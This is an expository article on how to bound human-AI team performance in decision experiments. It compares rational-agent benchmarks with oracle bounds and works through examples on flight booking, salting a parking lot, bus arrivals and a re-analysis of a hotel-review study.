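# Upper bounds on human-AI performance in decision experiments: informed rational agents and oracles

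## Decision problems, informed agents and oracles

Researchers usually study AI-assisted decisions through experiments. A participant reviews a series of cases, such as profiles of defendants who may or may not be re-arrested, receives an AI system's recommendation for each, and gives a final answer. The researchers then score the answers against what happened. Fok and Weld (2023) call this arrangement AI-advised decision making in *In Search of Verifiability*, a paper on why AI explanations rarely improve people's decisions. In some experiments, participants also judge the cases before seeing any advice, so researchers can compare the average scores of the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

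Most of this work aims for complementarity, meaning a team score above the better-alone score, which is the higher of the scores that the human and the AI reach separately. Teams often fall short of this. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites eight papers in which the team did worse than the AI alone. But falling short only counts against the team if it could have scored higher, and researchers need an upper bound on the team's score to know whether it could.

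Researchers have used two kinds of upper bound on human-AI performance. One is the score of a rational agent who has only the information the participants had. The other is the score of an oracle, who knows something no participant could know, either the right answer or whether the human or the AI is right on each case. The two bounds can differ greatly on the same data.

### The parts of a decision problem

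The vocabulary comes from statistical decision theory. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) assembled it for experimenters in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. One of their examples, a traveller deciding whether to book a flight, is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions.

The *state* is what the traveller does not yet know and the score depends on, in this case whether the flight will be delayed. A *signal* is any information the traveller sees about the state, such as the route, the carrier or an AI prediction. The *actions* are to book the flight or to pass on it. The *scoring rule* gives each action a score once the state is known. In Hullman and colleagues' version, booking scores 0.5 if the flight leaves on time and −1 if it is late. Passing scores −0.5 if the flight leaves on time and 0.8 if it is late.

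The last part is the *joint distribution*, which is how often each signal occurs together with each state. Suppose that 30 of every 100 flights run late. An AI system flags some flights as likely to be late. The traveller has checked the weather and knows whether there is a storm on the route.

| What the traveller sees | Late | On time | Chance of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI flag, storm | 10 | 2 | 83% |
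| AI flag, no storm | 14 | 12 | 54% |
| No flag, storm | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| No flag, no storm | 1 | 53 | 2% |

The right-hand column is Bayes' rule at work. Write v for the signal, θ for the state and π(v, θ) for the joint distribution. After seeing v, the rational agent's belief in θ is

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ_θ′ π(v, θ′)

which here just means dividing the late flights in a row by all the flights in that row.

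The best action depends on both the traveller's beliefs and the scoring rule. If the chance of delay is q, booking has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5q and passing has one of −0.5 + 1.3q. These scores are equal when q is about 36%, so a rational traveller books below that and passes above it. With other payoffs, the same beliefs could call for the opposite choice. Hullman and colleagues therefore want experimenters to tell participants the rule, because participants who have to guess it may be making good decisions for a different problem.

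### Baseline, benchmark and oracles

An agent who knows how often flights run late but sees no signal must treat all flights alike. The best policy is then to book every flight, which yields an average of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, called the *no-signal baseline*.

The *informed-agent benchmark* is the expected score of a rational agent who makes the best use of a stated set of signals. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, give a formula for it that comes to this:

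R(V) = Σ_v max_a Σ_θ π(v, θ) · S(a, θ)

Here S(a, θ) is the score of action a in state θ. For each signal, the agent picks the action with the highest expected score, and the formula adds up the results. An agent who sees only the AI's flag skips the 38 flagged flights and books the other 62, averaging 0.342. An agent who sees only whether there is a storm averages 0.270. An agent who sees both signals books only when there is neither a flag nor a storm, and averages 0.402.

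*Information value* is the gain a signal brings. The flag adds 0.292 to the baseline, and the storm adds a further 0.060 for someone who already has the flag.

Wu and colleagues note that no participant with the same signals can beat the benchmark in expectation. But someone who judges only twenty flights may well beat it by luck.

The *omniscient oracle* knows which flights will be late, always acts accordingly, and averages 0.590. The *selection oracle* sees the human's answer and the AI's answer on each item and takes whichever turns out better. If the human's answer follows the weather and the AI's follows the flag, the selection oracle is wrong only when both answers are, which happens on two punctual flights that both would not book and one late flight that both would. It averages 0.552.

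*Headroom* is the distance from the better-alone score up to a bound. The better-alone score here is the AI's 0.342.

| Upper bound | Average score | Headroom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informed agent with both signals | 0.402 | 0.060 |
| Selection oracle | 0.552 | 0.210 |
| Omniscient oracle | 0.590 | 0.248 |

A real team that scored 0.390 would have achieved four fifths of the possible improvement if the informed agent's score is the upper bound, but less than a quarter if the selection oracle's score is.

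The informed agent knows the joint distribution, which participants often do not. A benchmark that gives its agent this knowledge when participants lack it is therefore partly an oracle. In the flight example from Hullman and colleagues, the experimenter shows participants a set of past flights with their outcomes, and the agent works from the distribution in that sample instead of the true one. Many experiments provide no such sample. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a rational agent to find the best answer.

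When participants had enough information, a shortfall from the benchmark is easier to interpret. Hullman and colleagues identify four possible sources. The person may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the signal, revise their belief by the wrong amount, or hold a sound belief and still choose badly, for example through inattention. The person may also have misunderstood the task, which can contribute to any of the four.

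### What moves the benchmark

An extra signal cannot lower a rational agent's expected score. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, which Torsell (2024) sets out step by step in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose the agent can make a free observation with possible results k = 1, 2, …, and let f(a, k) be the part of action a's expected score that comes from cases where the result is k. An agent who skips the observation must choose one action for all results and gets max_a Σ_k f(a, k). An agent who looks first can choose a different action for each result and gets Σ_k max_a f(a, k). This is at least as high, because the best action for each result does at least as well as any action fixed in advance.

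The two are equal when the same action is best whatever the result, and the signal then has no value, though it may be informative. Suppose a travel column sorts flights into a group with a 20% chance of delay and a group with a 35% chance. The traveller learns something from the column, but both figures are under 36%, so the traveller books in either case and the column has no value for this decision.

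Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell finds forerunners of the result in Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

None of this applies to actual people, whose scores can fall when they get more information. Fok and Weld review experiments in which adding an explanation made participants more willing to accept the AI's wrong advice. Since more information can't lower the benchmark, the gap between the human score and the benchmark grows in such cases.

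Good's theorem compares having a signal with not having it. David Blackwell studied when one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem, whatever the actions and scores. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if a statistician can attain with A every risk (expected loss in each state) attainable with B. He proved that A is more informative than B whenever a statistician could simulate B's results by adding noise to A's, without further information about the state. For problems with two states, he also proved the converse. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

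Many pairs of signals, including the AI's flag and the storm, can't be ranked in this sense. The flag is worth more under the payoffs above, but the storm is worth more to a traveller who passes only when the chance of delay exceeds 70%. Flagged flights run late 63% of the time, so the flag alone never changes this traveller's decision, but a storm does because it raises the chance of delay to 75%.

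Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation of the AI's recommendation is a noisy or reduced version of the case features and the recommendation. A rational agent who has both of those and knows the joint distribution gains nothing from the explanation, so adding one to an experiment doesn't change the benchmark. If explanations raise a team's score, they must do it by helping people use information that was already on the screen.

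The informed agent's score depends on which actions are permitted. If the traveller can also buy a refundable ticket, which scores 0.3 whether or not the flight is late, the informed agent's score rises from 0.402 to 0.428 with no new information. The gain comes from flagged flights with clear weather, where passing averages only 0.2. The omniscient oracle still scores 0.590 because it knows the state and doesn't need a hedge. Restricting the actions can lower the informed agent's score. Guo and colleagues allow their rational agent only to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. They use this set-up to divide a team's shortfall into reliance loss (following the AI too often or too rarely overall) and discrimination loss (following it on the wrong items). If neither the human nor the AI suggests the refundable ticket, that agent can't buy it, and its score stays at 0.402.

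The best a rational agent could do on a task depends on which signals it sees and which actions it can take, so a rational benchmark is incomplete until both are specified. Two papers can report different rational benchmarks for the same task because they assume different signals or actions.

### An AI and a coin

The difference between the informed agent and the selection oracle is easiest to see when the human contributes nothing. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of a set of yes/no items, whichever answer it gives, and the human answers by flipping a coin. No other information about the items is available.

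The selection oracle fails only when both are wrong, which happens on 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the items. It scores 85%.

An agent who sees the AI's answer and the coin, and knows all these frequencies, should follow the AI every time and can expect to score 70%. The coin disagrees with the AI on half the items. The AI is right and the coin wrong on 35% of all items, and the reverse holds on 15%, so when they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is 35/50, or 70%. It is also 70% when they agree. No policy has a higher expected score, because the coin carries no information about the state.

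A team that scores 70% then falls 15 points short of the selection oracle but matches the informed agent. A right answer was available for the items that make up the 15-point gap, but gaining those points would have required knowing which items they were, and no one could have identified them from the information in the experiment.

Adding useless advisers also raises the oracle's score. With five independent coin-flippers beside the AI, at least one party is right on 99% of the items, so the oracle scores 99%, while the informed agent still scores 70%. With two coin-flippers and no AI, the selection oracle scores 75%, even though neither has any information about the answers.

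The selection oracle is still a valid upper bound, because nobody limited to choosing between the two answers can beat it. If it leaves almost no headroom, no way of choosing between these answers will produce much complementarity. A lot of headroom, however, is weak evidence that a team could have done better, because some unknown part of it is luck. In the flight example, the selection oracle leaves three and a half times as much headroom as the informed agent, even though the human does know something.

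### Grading by outcome and grading by what could be known

The two kinds of bound rest on two ways of judging the same choice. Hullman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry. Taking the umbrella was a mistake given the outcome, but it may have been right given the forecast, depending on the chance of rain and how bad it would have been to get wet.

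Studies of AI advice call the same issue appropriate reliance. Under the common definition, people rely appropriately when they accept the AI's correct recommendations and reject its incorrect ones. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded reliance*. They propose replacing it with *strategy-graded reliance*, under which accepting a recommendation is appropriate when one should expect the AI to do better than the human, and rejecting it is appropriate otherwise.

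Fok and Weld object that outcome grading is post hoc, since nobody can know whether they relied appropriately until the result is in. They also object that identical situations can get opposite grades. Suppose two people with exactly the same features apply for loans, and the AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Relying on the AI was then appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although no one could have told them apart. Fok and Weld also describe a task where the human has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. If an unsure person defers to the AI and hits the one case in 100,000 where it errs, this counts as inappropriate reliance under the outcome-graded definition, which seems plainly wrong.

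Guo and colleagues add a complaint that matters more in practice, because it affects what researchers do next. Teams that score below the AI alone seem to be under-using it, yet when researchers count outcomes in those experiments, they find that most losses come from people accepting wrong advice, which they label over-reliance. This can happen in the coin example if the participant follows the AI on a random 80% of items and flips the coin on the rest. The team then scores 66%. It gives a wrong answer that the AI recommended on 27% of items and rejects a right one on 7%. Researchers counting these outcomes would find almost four times as much over-reliance as under-reliance, even though the only way to raise this team's score is to follow the AI more.

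Strategy grading also has a gap, which Fok and Weld acknowledge. It depends on an expectation but leaves open what information the expectation uses. If the only information is each party's past accuracy, the best strategy is always to defer to the more accurate party, which can never beat that party's score alone. Details of the case can allow a better strategy. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where they know it tends to fail. The AI's recommendation can also help, for instance if its positive answers are nearly always right and only its negative ones need checking. Each choice of information is a different set of signals and so gives a different informed-agent benchmark. A person can also try to follow the strategy and still do badly if they misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's.

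The dispute matters much less on tasks where a person can check the AI's answers conclusively. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels and an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations make such a check possible. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the AI's answer when it checks out and otherwise works unaided, for an expected score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, gets 55% by the same method. Fok and Weld use the pair to show that near-perfect outcome-graded reliance is compatible with very different team scores. But a selection oracle would also score 82% and 55% if the AI's errors are independent of the human's, because the check adds to the person's signal whether the AI is right, which is enough to select as well as the oracle does. Maze puzzles are similar, since the person can trace the path the AI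 highlights, although a broken path does not prove that no other path exists. No such check is available for predictions about re-arrest or loan default, so the oracle's extra points are unattainable on those tasks.

Perception researchers judged performance against what could be known from the available information long before anyone applied such standards to AI advice. *Ideal Observer Theory* (Kersten and Mamassian, 2009) defines an *ideal observer* as one that makes the statistically best decision from uncertain sensory data, given the prior probabilities and the losses from errors. In the paper's example, the observer must tell from a noisy light reading whether a switch is set to high or low. The readings for the two settings overlap, so even the best rule sometimes picks the wrong one, and a person who errs on the same trials still meets the standard. Comparing people with the ideal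 observer therefore adjusts for the difficulty of the task, which a raw error rate does not.

Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, credits de Vries and Rose with bringing the idea to vision in the 1940s. They calculated that the intensity of the faintest spot an ideal observer can detect rises with the square root of the background's intensity. Human eyes follow this law only over a limited range, which Geisler thinks is one reason the theory got less attention than it deserved. He considers it a bad reason because the ideal observer is meant to model the physical limits on performance, not people. His method places the ideal observer first in front of the eye, then behind the lens, then behind the light receptors. The drop in its score from one place to the next measures the information lost between them. The method thus computes the informed-agent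 benchmark for the signals available at each place.

Ideal observer analysis gives an upper bound on performance. Wu and colleagues adapted it for experiments with charts, such as a temperature forecast shown to someone deciding whether to salt a parking lot, and added the no-signal baseline as a lower benchmark. A score halfway between the two means that the person gained half of what the chart was worth to a rational reader.

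## Reading forecasts from charts

The parking-lot example is invented, but Wu and colleagues describe it fully enough that a reader can work out every reference point by hand. They then apply the same calculations to two published experiments that had won awards for their design, and find problems in both that the original researchers had missed.

### Salting a parking lot

Each day the participant sees a chart of the forecast low temperature and decides whether to salt the lot. The participant loses 10 points for salting if the temperature stays above freezing, and 100 points for not salting if it freezes. The other two combinations carry no penalty, so the best possible score is zero.

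Each day's low temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 5°C and a standard deviation of 2, 3, 4 or 5°C, each equally often. A larger standard deviation makes a low below zero more likely.

If the chance of freezing is p, leaving the lot unsalted has an expected score of −100p and salting has one of −10(1 − p). These are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%. (Wu and colleagues put the threshold at 10%, which makes no difference here because none of the four chances lies between the two figures.)

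| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Expected score, no salt | Expected score, salt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2°C | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 |
| 3°C | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 |
| 4°C | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 |
| 5°C | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 |
| Average | 7.96% | −7.96 | −9.20 |

An agent who never sees the chart must choose one column for all days. The better column is "no salt", so the no-signal baseline is −7.96. An agent who sees the spread can choose the better column in each row, which means salting at 4 and 5 degrees but not at 2 and 3. The average of those four scores is −5.69, the informed-agent benchmark. The chart's information value is the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 2.27 points. The omniscient oracle salts on every freezing day and no others, and scores 0.

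A participant who averages −6.0 scores 1.96 points above the baseline, which is 86% of the way to the informed agent but only 25% of the way to the oracle. A researcher who used the oracle as the upper bound would conclude that the chart had mostly failed, although even a perfect reader covers just 29% of the distance from the baseline to the oracle. The rest depends on the weather on the day, which no chart in the experiment shows.

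Counting correct decisions would be an even worse way to measure performance. The informed agent salts on half of all days, and most of those days stay above freezing, so its decision turns out to be right only 55% of the time. Someone who never salts is right 92% of the time, even though they have a lower score.

One of the charts in the example displays only the mean, which is always 5°C, so the chart looks the same every day. A perfect reader still puts the chance of freezing at 7.96%, never salts, and scores −7.96. Wu and colleagues call the share of the information value that a chart leaves out its *information loss*. This is 100% for the mean-only chart and zero for the other three, which display the spread as an interval, a colour gradient or an animation. If participants did worse with the mean-only chart, the researcher would have learned nothing about how people read charts, because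 even good readers must do worse with it.

Jessica Hullman presented this work on a statistics blog in *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments* (2023), and a reader asked why researchers shouldn't just have people read the chance of freezing off the chart and pay them for correct answers. Hullman replied that the framework can analyse that task too. The reader then noted that unless the task includes a decision, researchers can't say how much a misreading matters. In the salting example, someone who misreads a spread of 2 degrees as 3 loses nothing, because both call for no salt, but someone who misreads 4 degrees as 3 leaves the lot unsalted and loses 1.62 points on average.

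### Misreading the chart and misusing it

A participant can fall short of the benchmark by failing to get the information from the chart, or by getting it and then responding badly. The raw score doesn't distinguish these two failures. Wu and colleagues separate them with the *calibrated behavioural score*, the score of a rational agent who sees the participants' responses instead of the chart.

To compute it, the researcher counts how often each state occurred with each response, and then replaces every response with the action that would have been best given those counts. With r for the response and π_B(r, θ) for how often it occurs together with state θ, the formula is

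R_B = Σ_r max_a Σ_θ π_B(r, θ) · S(a, θ)

This is the informed-agent formula with the response in the place of the signal. The result always lies between the baseline and the benchmark.

Suppose two participants report a chance of freezing each day, and the experimenter salts whenever the report exceeds 9%. The first participant tells the four charts apart perfectly but always reports half the true chance, so their highest report is 7.9%. The second reports 8% every day without looking at the charts. The experimenter never salts for either participant, so both score −7.96.

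Calibration separates the two participants' scores. The first participant's reports identify the day's spread, so an agent who knows how often it froze after each report can salt on the right days and score −5.69. The second participant's reports contain no information, so the calibrated score stays at −7.96.

Wu and colleagues express the two shortfalls as shares of the information value. *Belief loss* is how far the calibrated score falls below the benchmark, and *optimization loss* is how far the raw score falls below the calibrated score. The first participant has no belief loss and 100% optimization loss, and the second has the reverse.

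Calibration needs fairly detailed responses. If the participants had only been able to choose between "salt" and "no salt", both would have chosen "no salt" every day, and nobody could have told them apart. Calibration can still recover information from yes-or-no answers when people do very badly. Someone who reads the chart backwards, and salts only when the spread is narrow, scores about −11.5, well below the baseline, but their calibrated score is again −5.69.

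The terms "belief loss" and "optimization loss" describe the two losses only loosely. A participant who always halves the true chance of freezing may well be misreading the chart, but the resulting loss counts as optimization loss because the error is consistent. Optimization loss also includes any loss from not knowing how common freezing is. Belief loss includes the loss from any information that isn't reflected in the responses, so it is the same for a participant who reads the chart correctly and then disregards it as for one who never looks at it.

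### Effect sizes and bus arrivals

Wu and colleagues first re-analysed an experiment from *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020), in which 622 online participants played a fantasy sports game. On each of 32 trials, a chart showed the scores a team might get with and without a new player. Some participants saw intervals or density curves, while others saw quantile dotplots, where each of 20 dots stands for a 5% chance, or animations that flick through possible outcomes. On half of the trials, the charts also marked the means.

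On each trial, participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the new player than without. They also decided whether to spend $1 million of game money on the player. The award for a win was $3.17 million. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player, so the purchase was worthwhile only if the player raised that chance above 81.5%.

Dotplots led to the best estimates, with an average error of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 15 for the other charts (without marked means). However, they did not consistently lead to the best decisions. Kale and colleagues suggested that people may judge the same data differently for different purposes, and warned against assuming that accurate perception leads to good decisions.

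Each estimate implies a chance of winning, and therefore a decision. Wu and colleagues used this to put participants' estimates and decisions on one scale, working from the statistical models that Kale and colleagues had fitted to the responses. An agent who ignores the charts averages $1.57 million per trial, and one who reads them perfectly averages $1.77 million. The participants' actual decisions scored fairly close to the upper figure. The decisions implied by their estimates scored lower, but calibrating the estimates raised those scores considerably.

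So participants got much of the information from the charts and used it in their decisions, but had trouble expressing it as the number the researchers asked for. This fits the original data, since people underestimated the effect with every type of chart, and calibration corrects a consistent underestimate. Wu and colleagues think the question partly caused this trouble, because the chance of outscoring the old team is harder to read off these charts than the chance of winning, and only the chance of winning bears directly on the purchase. That is plausible, but participants also earned nothing for their estimates, and calibration can't distinguish errors caused by a confusing question from errors caused by the lack of payment.

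The second re-analysis changes how a study's main numerical result should be interpreted. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), 408 online participants decided when to arrive at a bus stop. Each made 40 decisions with one of ten displays, in one of three scenarios. In the brunch scenario, for example, participants earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch, and lost 14 per minute at the stop. If they missed the bus, they had to wait for the next one, which came about half an hour later.

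Fernandes and colleagues divided the expected payoff of each choice by the best expected payoff available. Participants who saw 50-dot dotplots reached 97% of the optimum, five percentage points more than participants who saw only a single predicted time.

An agent who never looks at the display and always arrives at the same well-chosen minute earns 92.1% of the optimum in the brunch scenario, 90.1% in the festival scenario and 96.4% in the museum scenario. Someone who earned 97% of the optimum would therefore have gained 62% of the information value at brunch, 70% at the festival and 17% at the museum. On the same scale, the dotplots' five-point advantage amounts to half or more of the forecasts' total value in the first two scenarios.

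In the bus experiment, the display with a single predicted time has the same benchmark as the full distributions, unlike the mean-only chart in the salting experiment. Every bus forecast had a different mean, so an agent who knows all the forecasts can recover the entire distribution from that one number. In that respect, the benchmark for this display is an oracle, because no participant could have done this at the start.

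Wu and colleagues also re-ranked the displays separately for each scenario, using all the trials. Text descriptions came first in every scenario, while the 50-dot dotplots came fourth in two scenarios and eighth in the other. This ranking deserves less weight than the result about the baseline, because the re-analysis could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly. The discrepancies were as large as 100 coins per decision, while the information value was only 69 to 93 coins. They matter less for the baseline result, since moving both the baseline and the benchmark by 100 coins changes the ratio between them by less than two percentage points.

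According to the calibrated scores, responses reflected more than 60% of the available information in every condition except the single predicted time in the festival scenario, where they reflected 47%. Much of the loss came from people choosing a poor arrival time given that information, especially those who saw intervals. Bus riders might benefit more from advice about when to leave than from a clearer chart.

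### When the benchmark is too hard to compute

In both experiments, the informed agent makes one choice after seeing one chart, so its score is easy to calculate. The calculation is harder when participants also decide what information to collect, as in *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (Nanayakkara, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

The study was about differential privacy, which protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to every answer an analyst receives. More precise answers reveal more about individuals, so the analyst works within a fixed privacy budget. Nanayakkara and colleagues built an interface that first shows rough estimates and then lets the analyst use the budget for "remeasures", which each make one estimate more precise.

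Fourteen people with experience in data analysis used it on three datasets. For each dataset, they answered four questions and had six remeasures to divide among the questions. They gave their answers as 95% intervals or as probabilities. They could earn up to $10 per dataset for accurate, confident answers, and the average was $6.06.

The simplest upper bound is the full $10, but earning it requires near-certainty about the true counts, which the noise is meant to prevent. The informed-agent benchmark would be the expected earnings of an agent who divides the six remeasures optimally. Finding that division is NP-hard, and the researchers judged it infeasible to compute.

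They avoided this problem by giving the agent six remeasures for every question, 24 in all, so there is no best division to search for. Extra information can't lower a rational agent's expected score, so this agent must earn at least as much as one who divides six remeasures perfectly among the questions. It earns $9.10, while an agent who commits to the best fixed division before seeing any estimates earns about $8.90. The true benchmark lies between these two figures, and they are close enough for most purposes.

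The researchers set the floor at the earnings of someone who knows only that each dataset has 1,000 records. Participants' earnings covered 59% of the distance from this floor to $9.10, or about 53% of the distance to the $10 maximum.

The researchers then calculated what a rational agent would have earned with the participants' own divisions of the remeasures. Participants lost 37% of the possible gain by reporting their answers badly and only 4% by dividing the remeasures badly. The second loss is small because a rational agent could already gain so much from the first rough estimates that remeasuring could add less than a tenth of the total gain. Participants missed 47% of what remeasuring could add.

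The looseness of the bound matters more for this last figure. The true benchmark could be some 20 cents below $9.10, which is trivial on a scale that spans over $7. But remeasuring was worth only about 60 cents, and participants seem to have missed about 30 cents of that. Up to two thirds of what they missed may have been impossible for anyone to earn. The study was also exploratory, with fourteen participants.

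### Checking a study before running it

The baseline, the benchmark and the information value don't depend on what participants do, so a researcher can calculate all three from the design alone and find out whether the study has a chance of detecting anything.

One check is whether the pay gives participants enough reason to read the chart. Suppose the salting experiment pays $1 per decision plus one cent per point, and points are negative, so they reduce the pay. An agent who ignores the chart expects 92.0 cents and a perfect reader expects 94.3 cents, a difference of only 2.5%. A participant who worked this out would have little reason to look at the chart. Wu and colleagues did the same calculation for the two published experiments.

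| Experiment | Expected pay, ignoring the chart | Expected pay, reading it perfectly | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salting, per decision | $0.92 | $0.94 | 2.5% |
| Fantasy sports | $1.66 | $2.17 | 31% |
| Bus, brunch | $1.98 | $2.05 | 3% |
| Bus, festival | $3.78 | $4.05 | 7% |
| Bus, museum | $2.44 | $2.48 | 2% |

The sports experiment gives participants a stronger incentive to use the charts because it has a cutoff. Participants started with $108 million in game money and received a bonus only for what they had above $150 million at the end, so they got no bonus for most of what they could earn without looking at the charts. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar deduction for the bus experiment. However, weak incentives do not prove that people ignored the displays, and average scores in the bus experiment were above the baseline in almost every condition.

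The other check is whether the possible improvement is large enough to detect. Hullman describes a study with a small information value as "dead in the water", since any large difference between charts would have to come from one of them failing badly. Wu and colleagues suggest including the information value in sample-size calculations. In the salting example, the average scores of perfect readers and people who never salt differ by 2.27 points, but a single unsalted freeze loses 100, so scores vary widely from day to day. By the standard formula, a researcher needs about 1,300 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If the researcher scores each decision by its expected result given the forecast, as Fernandes and colleagues did, about 70 per group are enough. Real charts will usually differ by much less, and detecting a difference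 one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many decisions.

A design can pass these checks and still produce poor results. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (2025) set the pay in advance so that making the best use of a chart would earn 35% more than ignoring it. Their 704 participants bid against a computer to sell an item that had cost them 85 coins. Whoever bid lower made the sale at their own price, so a higher bid meant more profit but a smaller chance of selling. Some charts showed the chance of winning at each bid, and others showed the expected profit for sellers with various costs.

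Average earnings fell below the no-signal baseline with every chart, and the calibrated scores were barely above it. Participants may have got more out of the charts than these results indicate, because calibration can't recover information that never affected a bid. Some participants said they had recognised the best bid but deliberately gone lower to be surer of a sale, and many bids stayed close to the seller's cost whatever the chart displayed.

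A follow-up with 240 people supports this explanation. Participants who trained with a chart for their own costs reached about 70% of the best possible profit while the outcome of each bid was certain. When outcomes became uncertain again, they fell to about 60%, no better than people without training. Some participants apparently valued a sure sale for its own sake. The informed agent maximizes only expected profit, so part of their shortfall may reflect their preferences rather than how well they read the chart.

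## Choosing between the human's answer and the AI's

In the chart experiments, participants had a single source of information and judged it on their own. An AI adviser adds a second opinion, which may be better or worse than the participant's. Guo and colleagues adapted the chart framework to this situation by defining a restricted rational agent, which can only choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Before choosing, the agent sees the case, the human's unaided answer, the AI's answer and any explanation.

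Limiting the agent to the human's answer or the AI's makes the benchmark depend on what the two can do. An agent free to give any answer might solve the case without either of them, and its score would then measure how hard the task is, not how much combining the two could help. Guo and colleagues' agent can improve its score only by working out whether to trust the human or the AI on each case.

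### Two kinds of loss in a small example

Suppose a bank employee and an AI each predict whether 100 loan applicants will repay, and each correct prediction scores one point. They agree on 60 applicants and disagree on the other 40. Of those 40, 20 have a salary and 20 are self-employed.

| Applications | Number | AI right | Human right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Different answers, salaried | 20 | 16 | 4 |
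| Different answers, self-employed | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 64 |

Write y for the correct answer, y_H for the human's and y_AI for the AI's. The better-alone score is

R∅ = max{ E[S(y_H, y)], E[S(y_AI, y)] }

which is 72 here. It is also the no-signal baseline for this restricted problem, since an agent who knows nothing about the individual case can only choose one party and stick with it.

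The informed-agent benchmark lets the choice depend on the signal v:

R = E_v[ max{ E[S(y_H, y) | v], E[S(y_AI, y) | v] } ]

An agent that sees both answers and the applicant's employment follows the AI for salaried applicants and the human for self-employed ones. It scores 48 + 16 + 12 = 76, so the headroom, Δ = R − R∅, is 4 points.

Guo and colleagues define a participant's *reliance level*, γ, as the share of disagreements in which the participant's final answer is the AI's. Cases where the participant and the AI agree don't count, because nobody can tell whom the participant followed. The informed agent has a reliance level of 50%. Suppose a real participant follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75%. If 18 of those 30 applicants are salaried and 12 are self-employed, the participant's expected score is B = 72.4, just above the better-alone score.

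The next step is to work out the best score anyone could get at that reliance level:

R_m(γ) = the highest expected score of an agent who follows the AI in exactly a share γ of disagreements

The agent ranks the disagreements by the AI's expected advantage over the human and follows the AI from the top of the list until it has used up its quota. Here it follows the AI for all 20 salaried applicants and for 10 of the self-employed, and scores 74. The two losses are then

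reliance loss = (R − R_m) / Δ = (76 − 74) / 4 = 50%

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / Δ = (74 − 72.4) / 4 = 40%

The participant achieved the remaining 10% of the headroom. If the two losses add up to more than 100%, the participant did worse than the better party alone.

Both losses are measured in points, not in distance from the ideal reliance level. If the human and the AI were equally good on every case, any reliance level would give the same score, so a participant who followed the AI far too often by some other standard would lose nothing. Discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge the AI or themselves, and the measure doesn't separate these causes. Guo and colleagues concede that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

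The method requires participants to answer before they see the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues state this as an assumption, but only one group of participants in the three experiments they re-analysed met it.

### Hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had written the fake ones. A simple classifier correctly classified 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

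People without help were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Those who saw the AI's answer were right 61.9% of the time. Also showing them highlights of the words that most influenced the classifier raised accuracy to 72.5%, and telling them instead that the AI was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6%.

In Guo and colleagues' re-analysis, the AI alone scored higher than the participants in every condition. It also scored higher than R_m, the best score possible at the participants' reliance levels. Participants rejected the AI's answers so often that they would have scored lower than the AI even if they had chosen perfectly which ones to reject. The benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

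By a rough calculation, if people's errors are independent of the AI's, a selection oracle scores 1 − 0.13 × 0.489, or 93.6%. It would score 93.5% if the human answers were coin flips. So even the oracle beats the AI alone by less than seven points, and nearly all of that gain comes from lucky human guesses.

Because the headroom is so small, losses expressed as a share of it become very large. Someone who follows the AI in 60% of disagreements can score at most about 81%, which is a reliance loss of nearly 200% if the oracle is the benchmark. Small differences between conditions are magnified too. Guo and colleagues report that the accuracy statement and the highlighted words led to similar reliance losses, but that discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement, and they suggest that the statement helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Lai and Tan found that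 people who saw the statement followed correct recommendations significantly more often than incorrect ones, while people who saw the highlighted words did not. But the same statement appeared beside every review, so it's unclear how it could have helped anyone decide which recommendations to reject. The two conditions also differ by only 2.1 points in accuracy.

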